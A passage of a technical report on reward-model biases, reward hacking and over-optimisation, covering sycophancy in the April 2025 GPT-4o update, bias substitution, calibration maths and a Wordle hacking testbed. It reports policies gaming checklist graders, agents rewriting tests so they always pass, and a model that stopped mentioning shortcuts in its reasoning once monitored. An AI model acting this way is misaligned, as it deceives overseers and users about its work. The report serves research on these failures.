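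A score can also favour longer responses without using any human preferences. In a training run by Mahmoud and colleagues (2026), which Lamparth and colleagues describe, an AI model graded responses against a checklist. Items that required something to be present carried 90.2% of the weight, and longer responses to the same prompt satisfied more of them.

**Agreement.** Annotators often prefer responses that match their own beliefs. Users are often right, so favouring agreement often helps a reward model score responses correctly. To separate agreement from correctness, Fein and colleagues kept only questions that the reward model answered correctly on its own, then added a suggested answer to the user's message. When the suggestion was wrong, the models agreed with the user in 24% to 63% of cases. The worst of the four newer models agreed with 58% of wrong suggestions and 99.6% of correct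 ones. They tried to remove the signal for agreement from the models' internal activity, but could not reduce harmful agreement without losing useful agreement or causing other problems.

**Confident tone.** Studies cited by Lamparth and colleagues found that annotators mark down expressions of uncertainty and are less likely to notice factual errors in assertive text. When Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before correct answers, the reward models' accuracy in choosing them over wrong answers fell by 22.6% on average. All five models also preferred wrong answers without the hedge to wrong answers with it. A policy trained on these scores is rewarded for sounding sure, whether or not it is right.

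**Formatting and style.** Headings, lists and an authoritative manner often accompany careful answers, and annotators reward them. The benchmark RM-Bench (Liu et al., 2025) tests whether a reward model can ignore length and formatting. Lamparth and colleagues report that its top-ranked model chose the better response in 89.0% of pairs when style favoured that response, but in 46.6%, which is below chance, when style favoured the worse one.

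An independent audit of Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, one of the recent models that Fein and colleagues tested, also found stranger preferences by rewriting responses without changing their length. The reward model favoured 10 of 17 candidate features that a strong AI judge disliked, including triple spaces between words and an invented quotation from a named official. A policy is unlikely to produce triple spaces by itself, but it may well invent supporting details.

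Fein and colleagues also found that reward models' scores correlate with how closely a text resembles the output of particular language models. The correlation averaged only about 0.1, but its magnitude reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some language models. They suggest that reward models learned these styles from preference data containing many of those models' responses. A policy could then raise its score by writing in one of those styles.

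**Option order.** When a question came with a list of answers, moving the correct one changed the reward models' results by 2% to 28%. The older model favoured the last option, and each newer model favoured at least one position. The source of this error is less clear than for length or agreement. A policy can't reorder the options in a prompt, but it can choose the option in the favoured position more often.

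### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the training signals had changed.

OpenAI trains ChatGPT's models with a weighted mixture of reward signals. The update added a signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changed how the model used memory, and included fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that user ratings sometimes favour agreeable responses. In terms of the conditions above, the policy had always been able to agree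 with users, and the new mixture rewarded it more for doing so. In its first post on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

Offline evaluations before launch generally looked good, and users who tried the model in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and chose to trust the positive results and release the model. The A/B tests shared the bias of the new reward signal because they measured the same kind of thing, including thumbs-up ratings. Bastani and colleagues describe the same problem when a second model shares the errors of the first.

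OpenAI, the developer, wrote this explanation a week after the launch and called it an early assessment. It includes no figures for the reward signals or for sycophancy, and it doesn't separate the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes.

### Bias substitution

Lamparth and colleagues show that removing a known bias from the score can move the policy towards a different exploitable feature. They call this bias substitution, and it happens because the features of responses are correlated with one another.

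A small example shows how. Let L, C and Q be the length, confidence and quality of a response, each with mean 0 and variance 1 under the reference policy, and suppose they are jointly normal. The true reward is Q, and the score is

S = L + C + Q

Suppose that longer responses tend to be better (length L has a correlation of 0.5 with quality Q) and less confident (a correlation of −0.5 with confidence C), and that confidence and quality are uncorrelated. Tilting with β = 1 moves the mean of each feature by its covariance with the score. The mean of L rises by 1 − 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, the mean of C by 0.5 and the mean of Q by 1.5.

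Suppose the developer now removes length from the score, leaving C + Q. As intended, the mean of L no longer rises. But the mean of C rises by 1, twice as much as before, because the pressure towards long responses had been holding confidence down. The mean of Q also rises by 1, so the real improvement is a third smaller than before. If longer responses had tended to be worse, the same correction would have raised the true reward.

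Lamparth and colleagues classify the results of a correction by comparing the policy optimised on the corrected score with the one optimised on the original score.

| Outcome | True reward | Other exploitable features |
|---|---|---|
| Successful mitigation | Rises | Unchanged |
| Contaminated success | Rises | Change |
| Bias substitution | Unchanged or falls | Change |
| Overcorrection | Falls | Unchanged |
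| Silent non-op | Unchanged | Unchanged |

A correction's class may also depend on the data used to fit it, for example whether the labels came from humans or an AI judge. Lamparth and colleagues treat this sensitivity as a separate failure.

They prove that results on a fixed benchmark can't distinguish between successful mitigation, contaminated success, bias substitution and overcorrection, even if the benchmark includes the true reward of every response. The proof keeps the benchmark, the score and the correction the same and changes only the reference policy. The benchmark results stay the same, but the correlations between features change, and so do the optimised policies. In the example above, changing the sign of the correlation between length and quality is enough to turn a loss into a gain.

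To test the idea in practice, they trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO and the Skywork reward model. They subtracted a penalty of 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens from the score and ran each setting with four random seeds.

| Measure | No penalty | Penalty 4 | Penalty 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response length (tokens) | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Accuracy on multiple-choice questions | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
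| Accuracy on open-ended questions | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Average confidence the model stated | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Calibration error of stated confidence | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |

The penalty shortened responses and did not change multiple-choice accuracy, but at the highest setting the model became more confident and was wrong more often on open-ended questions. Training without a penalty left accuracy and confidence close to their starting values, so the penalty caused both increases. Agreement with users who challenged correct answers showed no clear trend.

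Lamparth and colleagues interpret this as harmful bias substitution, because a length penalty discourages hedging and reward models favour confident answers. The evidence of harm is stronger than the evidence for that explanation. Stated confidence rose by only 0.04, while open-ended accuracy fell by 0.15, and they did not test whether the policy's scores depended more on confidence after training. The experiment also covers only one policy, one reward model and one set of training prompts, and the confidence interval for accuracy at the highest penalty is wide, from 0.29 to 0.52.

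A correction can appear to work on pooled data but fail within individual prompts, where best-of-n selection happens. In a second experiment, Lamparth and colleagues drew 64 responses to each prompt and applied a published length correction to the five reward models that Fein and colleagues had tested. The correlation between length and score across all prompts fell from 0.316 to 0.037, but the average size of the correlation within prompts rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116. The selected responses were worse for two of the reward models, better for two and about the same for the fifth.

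In 14,375 responses by eight language models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, those that endorsed the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than the others. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that a length penalty could also favour flattery.

One proposed test of a corrected score uses the policy's own outputs. The developer runs best-of-n or a short reinforcement learning run with the corrected score, starting from at least two reference policies of different origins. The developer then measures how much true reward changed and how the new responses changed in length, confidence, sycophancy and any other feature that the correction did not target. With exact values for these quantities, the developer can distinguish the outcome classes. In practice, the test needs gold labels for the new responses, and it can't detect a shift to a feature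 that nobody measured. None of the 30 published corrections that Lamparth and colleagues surveyed came with all the evidence needed to certify success.

### Gaming a check or a monitor

A policy can exploit automatic checks because they cover only part of what people want, though they look harder to exploit than a reward model. In the run by Mahmoud and colleagues, a weak language model graded each response against a checklist. The policy earned credit for more items as training went on, but a panel of stronger judges rejected 39% of these new credits early in training and 65% at the end. The policy had learned to earn credit by meeting half of a two-part item, implying what the item required it to state, or covering roughly the right topic.

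Judges who rated the responses without the checklist scored the trained policy above the starting model only on completeness, by 1.07 points on a seven-point scale, and below it on factual correctness, conciseness, relevance and overall quality. Lamparth and colleagues note that these ratings come from a single training run. Agents that can run code can pass a check more directly. For example, Wang and colleagues describe agents that could rewrite a software test so that it always passes.

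A monitor creates a similar problem if its verdict becomes part of the reward. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally covered a model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

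A policy can avoid such a penalty by giving up shortcuts or by not mentioning them in its reasoning, and if it only stops mentioning them, it keeps whatever they gain. The fall in visible shortcuts therefore overstated the improvement, and the reasoning became less useful for finding the shortcuts that remained. Google cited the case as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

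### When hacking fails to emerge

Flawed rewards do not always produce hacking. A 2026 blog post, *A gated Wordle testbed for hacking-vs-benign attribution from logs*, reports seven failed attempts to make it emerge. In Wordle, a player has six turns to guess a secret word. After each guess, green tiles mark letters in the right place and yellow tiles mark letters that belong elsewhere in the word. The author trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small language model, to play with a list of 156 words. The true reward was higher when the model solved the game in fewer turns.

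The proxy scores rewarded tiles, and some gave too much credit to yellow ones. Before using a proxy, the author required that a competent policy score at least 1.5 times as much as random play on it, and that the proxy have a correlation of at least 0.30 with the true reward. The most flawed proxy that passed had a ratio of 1.72 and a correlation of 0.67. A proxy that rewarded only yellow tiles failed these checks.

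In the early attempts, the policy gained proxy score by playing better. In two of these attempts, it solved 66.5% and 68% of games, compared with 57.5% for the starting policy. The author then calculated that when the score was the average reward per turn, a policy that hacked it by collecting yellow tiles instead of solving the word gained only about 0.03 to 0.04, so solving remained a good way to score.

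Once rewards were summed over all turns, a policy that prolonged the game could collect about 3.2 to 3.4, compared with 2.0 to 2.1 for a fast solver. In ordinary play, the starting policy's six-turn games already earned about twice as much as its two-turn games. The average game did lengthen to six turns partway through training, but it was back to 3.75 turns by the end. Removing the KL penalty in the final attempt did not produce hacking either. The four conditions therefore make exploitation likely, but they do not guarantee that a particular run will learn it or keep it.

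To obtain hacking policies, the author trained the model to imitate a program written to choose words with high expected yellow-tile rewards. The first policy to pass the author's test for hacking solved only 12.5% of games. In a subtler version, the program collected yellow tiles for about four and a half turns and then tried to solve the word. The resulting policy solved 64.5% of games, compared with 53% for the starting policy, which would have looked like an improvement to a developer who checked only that figure. But it took longer, and its true reward fell from 0.245 to 0.207.

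An earlier version seemed to lower the true reward by 0.051, but two repetitions of the same recipe changed it by −0.002 and +0.002. The author withdrew the result as a case of the winner's curse.

The study then examined whether logs from an older policy could reveal hacking in a new one. Off-policy evaluation estimates a new policy's performance from games that another policy played, giving more weight to games that the new policy would have been more likely to play. If the policies differ greatly, a few games receive almost all the weight and the estimate becomes unreliable.

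With 2,000 logged games, the method worked well for a harmless variant of the logging policy. It estimated a proxy score of 0.397, and direct tests gave between 0.385 and 0.401. After weighting, the effective sample size was 64% of the logged games. It was 0% for all three hacking policies tested this way, but also only 3% for a policy that had become much better at Wordle. A low percentage therefore reflected how far a policy had moved from the logging policy rather than whether it was hacking.

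Another measure, how often a policy chose words that the logging policy would almost never have played, looked more promising. The hacking policies did this in 15% to 16% of their moves, and the harmless and improved policies in 5% or less. The author treats this as a pattern to investigate, because a hacking policy could in principle use only familiar words. In a stricter comparison, the author matched a hacking policy with a harmless one at a similar distance from the logging policy. None of six statistics from the logs passed a preset test of whether it responded to hacking rather than to distance.

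The off-policy results come from a single random seed, and all the hacking policies learned from scripted programs that exploited the same flawed proxy. A larger model may find strategies that a 0.5-billion-parameter model misses, and longer tasks may offer more ways to exploit a score than a six-turn game with 156 words.

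## Reward over-optimisation as a failure of calibration

Optimising a flawed score often improves the true reward at first. To find the point where over-optimisation begins, researchers need gold labels at many strengths of optimisation. Collecting that many from people is too expensive, so the main experiments use a model to produce the labels.

### A gold reward model in place of people

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, ran the founding experiment on reward over-optimisation at OpenAI. They took InstructGPT's reward model, with 6 billion parameters, as the gold standard. They labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, marking the one with the higher gold score as preferred, and kept a tenth of the pairs for testing. They trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimised a policy of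 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, using best-of-n or reinforcement learning with PPO, and tracked the proxy and gold scores as the policy moved away from its starting point.

The gold score rose and then fell while the proxy score kept rising. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, Gao and colleagues found that two formulas fitted the gain in gold score:

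best-of-n: R(d) = d(α_bon − β_bon · d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α_RL − β_RL · log d)

Here α and β are numbers fitted to each proxy, and this β is not the strength of optimisation, which is also written β. The best-of-n curve is a parabola that peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence at the peak. The reinforcement learning curve falls more slowly, returning to zero at e times the distance of its peak, or about 7.4 times the KL divergence there.

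Gao and colleagues chose these formulas by trying several, without a theory behind them. But they settled on the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted results up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula is infinitely steep at d = 0, so they think it probably fails near that point.

Larger proxies did better. The β coefficients shrank smoothly as the proxy grew, roughly with the logarithm of its size, and for reinforcement learning a single α fitted every size. More training data also raised the gold score and reduced over-optimisation, but less regularly. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size barely beat chance. Policy size had little effect on over-optimisation. A policy of 6 billion parameters gained less than the smaller one because it started from a better position, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence,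 with almost the same gap between proxy and gold.

When Gao and colleagues varied the KL penalty during reinforcement learning, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved. The penalty made training settle earlier, so it acted like early stopping. It also raised the proxy score at a given KL divergence without raising the gold score, which widened the gap between the two. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may be sensitive to training settings.

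They also calibrated the proxies in a limited sense. After the experiments, they multiplied each proxy's scores by a constant chosen to match the gold model's preference probabilities on held-out pairs. This doesn't change the ranking of responses, so it could not have prevented the fall under best-of-n.

The design leaves out one source of error, because a gold model can't reproduce the ways people's labels may differ from what they want. Gao and colleagues also suspected that their gold and proxy models were more alike than a reward model and a person would be.

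### What later experiments changed

The rise and fall also appears in experiments with open models. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) used a gold model of 7 billion parameters and proxies of 7 million to 1.3 billion, and flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement between people. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) found the same pattern under PPO with a gold model of 6.7 billion parameters and a proxy of 1.3 billion.

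In Coste and colleagues' setup, a KL penalty with a weight of 0.2 eliminated over-optimisation for a single reward model but significantly reduced final performance. This is compatible with Gao and colleagues' finding, because a penalty large enough to hold the policy before the peak also prevents it from reaching peak performance.

The exact shape of the curve is less certain than its rise and fall. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train a policy directly on preferences, without a separate reward model, and used GPT-4's judgements as the gold standard. The reinforcement learning formula also fitted these results, but the best-of-n formula, a parabola in d, fitted about as well.

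Gao and colleagues could not find a clean law for the amount of training data. Aouad and colleagues propose one. In their model, responses have independent, normally distributed true rewards with standard deviation σ, and a fraction p of all responses is relevant to any given prompt. A policy that learns about the rewards only from M comparisons, and moves at most K nats from the reference policy, can gain no more than

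σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Past a certain divergence K, moving further brings no benefit, because the comparisons hold no more information. The useful divergence grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so a hundred times as many comparisons increase it by only about 4.6 nats. The ceiling on the gain rises even more slowly. If every response were relevant to every prompt, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise the ceiling by 37%.

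To test this, Aouad and colleagues trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and recorded the highest gold score each reached with best-of-n, for n up to 8,192. For the smallest proxies, a curve in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation, a curve in log M explained 99.0%, and a curve in √M explained 80.3%, so the results couldn't distinguish the two logarithmic laws for these proxies. They found the same pattern when they replaced best-of-n with exponential tilting over the sampled responses.

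Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, extended the experiment to AI judges. They trained a 32-billion-parameter judge on pairs of Reddit stories labelled by readers' votes, and used it as the gold standard. They then trained smaller judges on its verdicts and used them to train policies to write stories. At each step, the policy wrote two stories for a prompt, the small judge chose one, and the policy was updated towards the chosen story. One group of judges reasoned in writing before choosing, and the other answered immediately.

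When a policy was trained against a reasoning judge with 4 billion parameters, its gold Elo rating rose to 803 and then fell to 501 by step 460. A policy trained against an untrained judge of the same size peaked lower but ended slightly higher, at 542. On a fixed set of stories, the reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge more often than the judges that answered immediately, but policies trained against the immediate judges reached the higher peak in seven of eight matched comparisons. Some half-trained reasoning judges also produced better policies than their later, more accurate versions.

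Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that proxies with the same error on held-out pairs would be equally robust to optimisation, but Raychev and colleagues' results count against relying on that. Their results don't establish that reasoning itself was the cause, because the two groups were also trained by different methods, and a follow-up with another gold judge was inconclusive. Still, the mismatch between error and robustness is what one would expect if a judge's accuracy, like its calibration, is specific to the stories it was measured on.

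### A small example that over-optimises

In the earlier example with two features, φ₂ raised the score but had no effect on quality, so the true reward never fell. Suppose instead that large values of φ₂ in either direction make a response worse:

Y = φ₁ − 0.5φ₂²

S = φ₁ + 0.5φ₂

Under the reference policy, φ₁ and φ₂ are still independent standard normal variables. Tilting at strength β still moves the mean of φ₁ to β and the mean of φ₂ to 0.5β, without changing their variances. The average of φ₂² is therefore 0.25β² + 1, and the average true reward is

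β − 0.125β² − 0.5

| β | KL divergence (nats) | Average score | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 10 | 5.0 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 22.5 | 7.5 | 1.0 |
| 8 | 40 | 10.0 | −0.5 |

The true reward peaks at 1.5 when β = 4, where the average score is 5. At β = 8, the policy is no better than the starting policy, although the average score has doubled again.

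The KL divergence is 0.625β², so d = 0.79β. In terms of d, the gain in true reward is

d(1.26 − 0.2d)

This is the form that Gao and colleagues fitted to best-of-n, and the score rises linearly, as 1.58d. We can also check their explanation of the two coefficients here. They attribute the gap between the proxy's slope and α to random error in the score, the regressional kind of Goodhart's law. In the example, α is 1.26, which is 80% of the proxy's slope of 1.58. The same share of the gain was real when φ₂ was harmless.

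Gao and colleagues attribute most of the β term to extremal Goodhart, in which a relation that held for ordinary responses breaks down for unusual ones. Here φ₂ does little damage at first, because most reference responses have small values of it, but the damage grows with the square of the shift. Independent normal error alone could not bend the curve downwards, so they conclude that something else contributed to the bend in their data. Heavy-tailed error is another possible cause.

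### The downturn lies beyond the labelled data

The calibration curve is the average true reward at each score. For normal variables it follows from standard formulas. Among responses with S = s, φ₁ has mean 0.8s, and φ₂ has mean 0.4s and variance 0.8, so

E[Y | S = s] = 0.8s − 0.08s² − 0.4

This rises until s = 5, where it equals 1.6, and then falls. Under the reference policy the score has a standard deviation of 1.12, so a score of 5 is about 4.5 standard deviations above the mean. Only about 4 reference responses in a million score that high, so a developer who labels 10,000 of them has a 4% chance of seeing one. Yet at β = 4, half of the optimised policy's responses score above 5.

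With 1,000 labels, the developer could detect that the curve bends, but not whether it levels off, keeps rising slowly or falls beyond the labelled range. Extrapolating a parabola would give the right answer here only because the example was built from one.

Suppose the developer instead calibrates with a straight line. The best fit on the reference policy is f = 0.8S − 0.5. Its residuals average zero, and it typically differs from the true calibration curve by only 0.14, while the true reward has a standard deviation of 1.22. It would pass most checks on reference data. At β = 4, however, the average calibrated score is 3.5 and the average true reward is 1.5. At β = 8, they are 7.5 and −0.5. This example shows why Higuchi and colleagues measure a reward model's error under the optimised policy.

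### The overestimate equals an average residual

The error in the calibrated score after optimisation has an exact expression. Let f be any score and let the residual be Y − f. Let W be the ratio of a response's probability under the new policy to its probability under the reference policy. Then

E_new[Y] − E_new[f] = E_new[Y − f] = E_ref[W · (Y − f)]

The first step only moves the subtraction inside the average. Landesberg and Narayan base their transport audit on this step. The second step replaces an average over the new policy with a weighted average over the reference policy. It requires that both policies get the same prompts and that the reference policy gives some probability to everything the new policy writes.

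If f is calibrated overall on the reference policy, the residuals average zero there, and W always averages 1, so the right-hand side is the covariance between W and the residual. The score overestimates the new policy when training has raised the probability of responses with negative residuals, and underestimates it when training has raised the probability of responses with positive ones. For the straight-line score above, the covariance is −0.125β², which is −2 at β = 4, the gap between 3.5 and 1.5.

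This also suggests why a KL penalty gave Gao and colleagues disappointing results. A penalty limits how far W is from 1 on average, but it doesn't change the residuals or stop the policy from using its limited divergence to favour responses that the proxy overrates.

### A score calibrated within each prompt

Now suppose that f is exactly calibrated within each prompt under the reference policy, and that the new policy is the exact tilt of the reference policy by f. Then

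W = exp(β · f) / Z(x)

For a given prompt, W depends only on f, so all responses with the same score have the same W. Their residuals average zero, so the product of W and the residual averages zero at every score and therefore overall. This means that the average true reward equals the average score for every prompt, at any strength of optimisation.

The true reward can't fall as β increases. It equals the average of f under the tilted policy, which changes at a rate equal to the variance of f under that policy, and a variance is never negative.

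The five-bin judge from the start of the report, which is overconfident only in its top bin, shows the difference. We treat the 1,000 responses in that table as a sample for one prompt, and compare tilting by the judge's own scores with tilting after correcting the top bin's score to 0.40.

| β | Original judge: average score | Original judge: accepted | Corrected judge: average score and accepted |
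|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 0.72 | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| 10 | 0.84 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| 20 | 0.89 | 0.41 | 0.69 |
| Limit | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.70 |

With the original judge, acceptance rises slightly, then falls below its starting value as more of the policy's responses land in the overrated bin. With the corrected judge, the responses concentrate in the 0.7 bin, where 70% are acceptable.

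Best-of-n gives the same guarantee. It picks the response with the highest f, so the choice depends only on the scores, and the winner's true reward at any given score still equals that score on average. The average highest score never falls as n grows, so the average true reward doesn't either.

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, prove a more general result that also covers uncalibrated scores. Rank the responses to a prompt by score, from u = 0 for the lowest to u = 1 for the highest, and let Q(u) be the average true reward at rank u. The winner's average true reward is

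V(n) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) · n · u^(n−1) du

As n grows, the factor n · u^(n−1) puts more weight on the highest ranks. At n = 64, about half of the weight is on the top 1% of scores. Gui and colleagues show that V can fall only if Q decreases somewhere, and that V never has more turning points than Q. Calibrating within each prompt removes these decreases by moving overrated responses to their correct ranks.

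In best-of-n sampling, a defect confined to a small top fraction of scores has almost no effect until n approaches the inverse of that fraction. In the two-feature example, that inverse is around 250,000. Best-of-16 raises the true reward from −0.5 to 0.84, best-of-1,000 raises it to 1.44, and it doesn't start to decline until n is well over 100,000.

Gui and colleagues found that downturns were rare among real reward models. They examined 13 models on five tasks, with 32 responses per prompt. In 6 of the 65 model-task combinations, all on a programming benchmark, the responses in the top eighth of scores were worse than average. One model, Eurus-RM-7B, did best at n = 2 and lost 5.9 percentage points of correctness by n = 32. For three other models, any selection made the programs worse, by as much as 17 points. Pools of 32 responses can't show what would happen at a much larger n, or after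 training that moves a policy further.

### What the guarantee requires of the score

Calibration has to hold within each prompt, because Z(x) differs between prompts. Suppose a judge gives every response either 0.9 or 0.5, and two prompts are equally common:

| | Share of responses scored 0.9 | Accepted when scored 0.9 | Accepted when scored 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | 60% | 100% | 10% |
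| Prompt B | 20% | 60% | 70% |

Pooled over both prompts, the judge is perfectly calibrated: experts accept 90% of the responses scored 0.9 and 50% of those scored 0.5. Strong tilting makes the policy produce only responses scored 0.9 for both prompts. The average score is 0.9, but experts accept only 80% of the responses. For prompt B, acceptance falls from 68% to 60%, because the judge gives the higher score to the responses experts accept less often. The pooled figures didn't show this error because most of the responses scored 0.9 came from prompt A.

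Calibration also doesn't supply information that the score lacks. In the two-feature example, the exactly calibrated score is 0.8S − 0.08S² − 0.4. Tilting on it gives an average true reward of 0.93 at β = 4 and 1.50 at β = 20, and the average keeps rising toward 1.6 as β increases. Tilting on a perfect score would reach 3.9 at β = 4, because it could raise φ₁ without changing φ₂. The calibrated score still depends only on the sum of the two features, so tilting on it can at best concentrate the samples at S = 5.

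Aouad and colleagues prove a stronger guarantee for a different score. They score each response by its average true reward given all the labels collected, calculated by Bayes' rule. Over repeated draws of rewards and labels, the average true reward then equals the average score for any policy, tilted or not, that chooses responses using only the prompt and those labels. Smith and Winkler recommend this kind of score as a remedy for the optimiser's curse, and Ben-Haim's objection about where the distributions come from applies here too. Ordinary reward model training does not produce such scores.

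### Trained policies are not exact tilts

*How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026), a paper on choosing which responses to label, assumes the exact tilt in order to design a method, as do most theoretical papers on the subject, and describes it as a simplifying assumption. Gao and colleagues' results show how far real training can be from it. The exact tilt is the policy with the smallest KL divergence for a given average score. Their reinforcement learning runs, mostly without a KL penalty, diverged far more than best-of-n for a similar improvement, so the policies had changed in ways that the score did not require.

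Such changes break the guarantee because W no longer depends only on the score and the prompt. In the two-feature example, where the score is exactly calibrated, suppose φ₂ is easier to change than φ₁ during training. A policy that raises the mean of φ₂ to 2 and leaves φ₁ alone moves by only 2 nats. Its average calibrated score rises from −0.5 to 0.22, while its true reward falls from −0.5 to −2.5. The score was calibrated for the usual mixture of φ₁ and φ₂ at each value of S, and the new policy changes that mixture. Length caused the same problem for the judge in the first section.

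Training can also reach responses that the reference policy almost never writes. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026), a comparison of best-of-n with reinforcement learning for image generators, explains why an exact tilt can do little of this. The tilt gives no probability to anything that the reference policy can't produce, and if scores lie between 0 and 1, it can't make any response more than e^β times as likely as before. At β = 5, the limit is a factor of 148, so a response that the reference policy writes once in ten million attempts would appear at most 15 times in a million.

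Reinforcement learning has no such limit. Each update starts from the previous update's policy, so a response that is initially extremely rare can become common after enough steps. Gold labels collected on the reference policy include almost no examples of such a response, so its residual could be anything.

### Why every useful proxy is still hackable

The guarantee seems to contradict a well-known theorem in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022). The paper calls a proxy and a true reward hackable if switching from one policy to another can raise the proxy while lowering the true reward. It proves that, over the set of all policies, including those that choose actions at random, the only unhackable pairs are those in which one reward is trivial, meaning that it gives every policy the same value, or the two rewards are equivalent, meaning that they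 rank all policies identically.

The condition is so strict because policies can choose responses at random. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses with true rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1, and proxy scores of 0, 0.6 and 1. The proxy ranks the responses perfectly. One policy always gives the middle response, and another gives the best response 55% of the time and the worst 45% of the time. The first policy has the higher average proxy score (0.60 against 0.55), but the second has the higher average true reward (0.55 against 0.50). Because average reward is linear in the probabilities, any distortion in the spacing between scores allows a reversal like this. For a single prompt, a non-trivial proxy avoids such reversals only if it equals the true reward up to a shift and a positive multiplier.

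Skalse and colleagues show that the theorem still holds for the set of all nearly optimal policies, the set of all nearly deterministic policies, and any set that includes every small variation of some policy. For a finite set in which at least two policies behave differently, however, there is always a non-trivial unhackable proxy that is not equivalent to the true reward. In their example, a robot either cleans or skips each of three equally important rooms. Rewarding it for only two of the rooms is unhackable, but rewarding it for only one is hackable, because cleaning that room alone would then score higher than cleaning the other two.

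Skalse and colleagues compare all pairs of policies, whereas the guarantee for calibrated scores covers only the path that starts at the reference policy and follows the exact tilts as β rises. Their theorem needs small sideways variations in policy, and that path includes none. A calibrated score is still hackable in their sense unless it is trivial or equivalent to the true reward. For example, the policy that raised only φ₂ scored higher than the reference policy on the calibrated score but lower on the true reward. Whether training produces such a policy depends on the training method, and calibration on the reference policy can't rule it out.

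Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict". It counts a pair of policies as evidence even if no training run would go from one to the other, and they note that a hackable proxy is far from certain to produce hacking. They conclude that developers have to prevent hacking by limiting either the set of possible policies or the optimisation.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking in a way that is closer to practice. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under a base policy, and optimising it counts as reward hacking only if the resulting policy has a lower true reward than the base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses this definition in its proofs and describes it as less strict than that of Skalse and colleagues.

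In the two-feature example, the raw score has a correlation of 0.73 with the true reward under the reference policy. As tilting on the raw score increases, the true reward starts falling at β = 4, and by this definition the tilting becomes reward hacking once β passes 8. Exact tilting on a score calibrated within each prompt never becomes reward hacking, because the true reward starts at the reference policy's level and does not fall.

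## Correcting the score overall and for particular features

A score calibrated within every prompt would prevent over-optimisation under exact tilting, but checking calibration for each prompt takes more gold labels than most developers can collect, so practical corrections are coarser. The simplest applies one formula to every score, and stronger ones also use features of the response, such as its length.

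### One map for every score

Platt scaling turns a score into a probability with an S-shaped curve. For a score S between 0 and 1, the corrected score f satisfies

logit(f) = a · logit(S) + b, where logit(p) = log(p / (1 − p))

Logistic regression chooses the a and b that make the observed gold labels most probable. A positive b raises every score, and an a below 1 pulls the scores together. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (Li, 2026) uses this form to correct the combined verdicts of several judges. For a reward model's raw output, S replaces logit(S). Fitting two numbers takes few labels, but it allows only one family of curves. The paper therefore adds beta calibration, which gives log(S) and log(1 − S) separate slopes so that confident approvals and confident rejections can be corrected differently.

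Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher score never means a worse response on average. The developer sorts the labelled responses by score and computes the average gold label at each score. Wherever an average is lower than the one before it, the developer merges the two groups and uses their pooled average for both. The developer repeats this until the averages never fall as the score rises. The result is the non-decreasing map with the smallest squared error on the labels, and the corrected scores have the same average as the labels.

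The five-bin judge from the first section, which is overconfident in its top bin, shows how the two methods differ.

| Proxy score | Accepted | After Platt scaling | After isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.10 |
| 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| 0.9 | 0.40 | 0.69 | 0.60 |

The Platt fit has a = 0.46 and b = −0.21. It lowers the Brier score from 0.242 to 0.234, but the top bin still has the highest score, with a corrected value of 0.69 against a true value of 0.40. Isotonic regression merges the top two bins, where the expert accepted 180 of 300 responses, and lowers the Brier score to 0.223.

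### What an increasing map can and cannot change

Platt scaling with a positive a is strictly increasing, so it never changes which of two responses has the higher score. Best-of-n therefore picks the same response before and after the correction, for every n. Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2025) prove this in *InfAlign*, using the fact that best-of-n weights a response only by its rank, which a strictly increasing map leaves unchanged.

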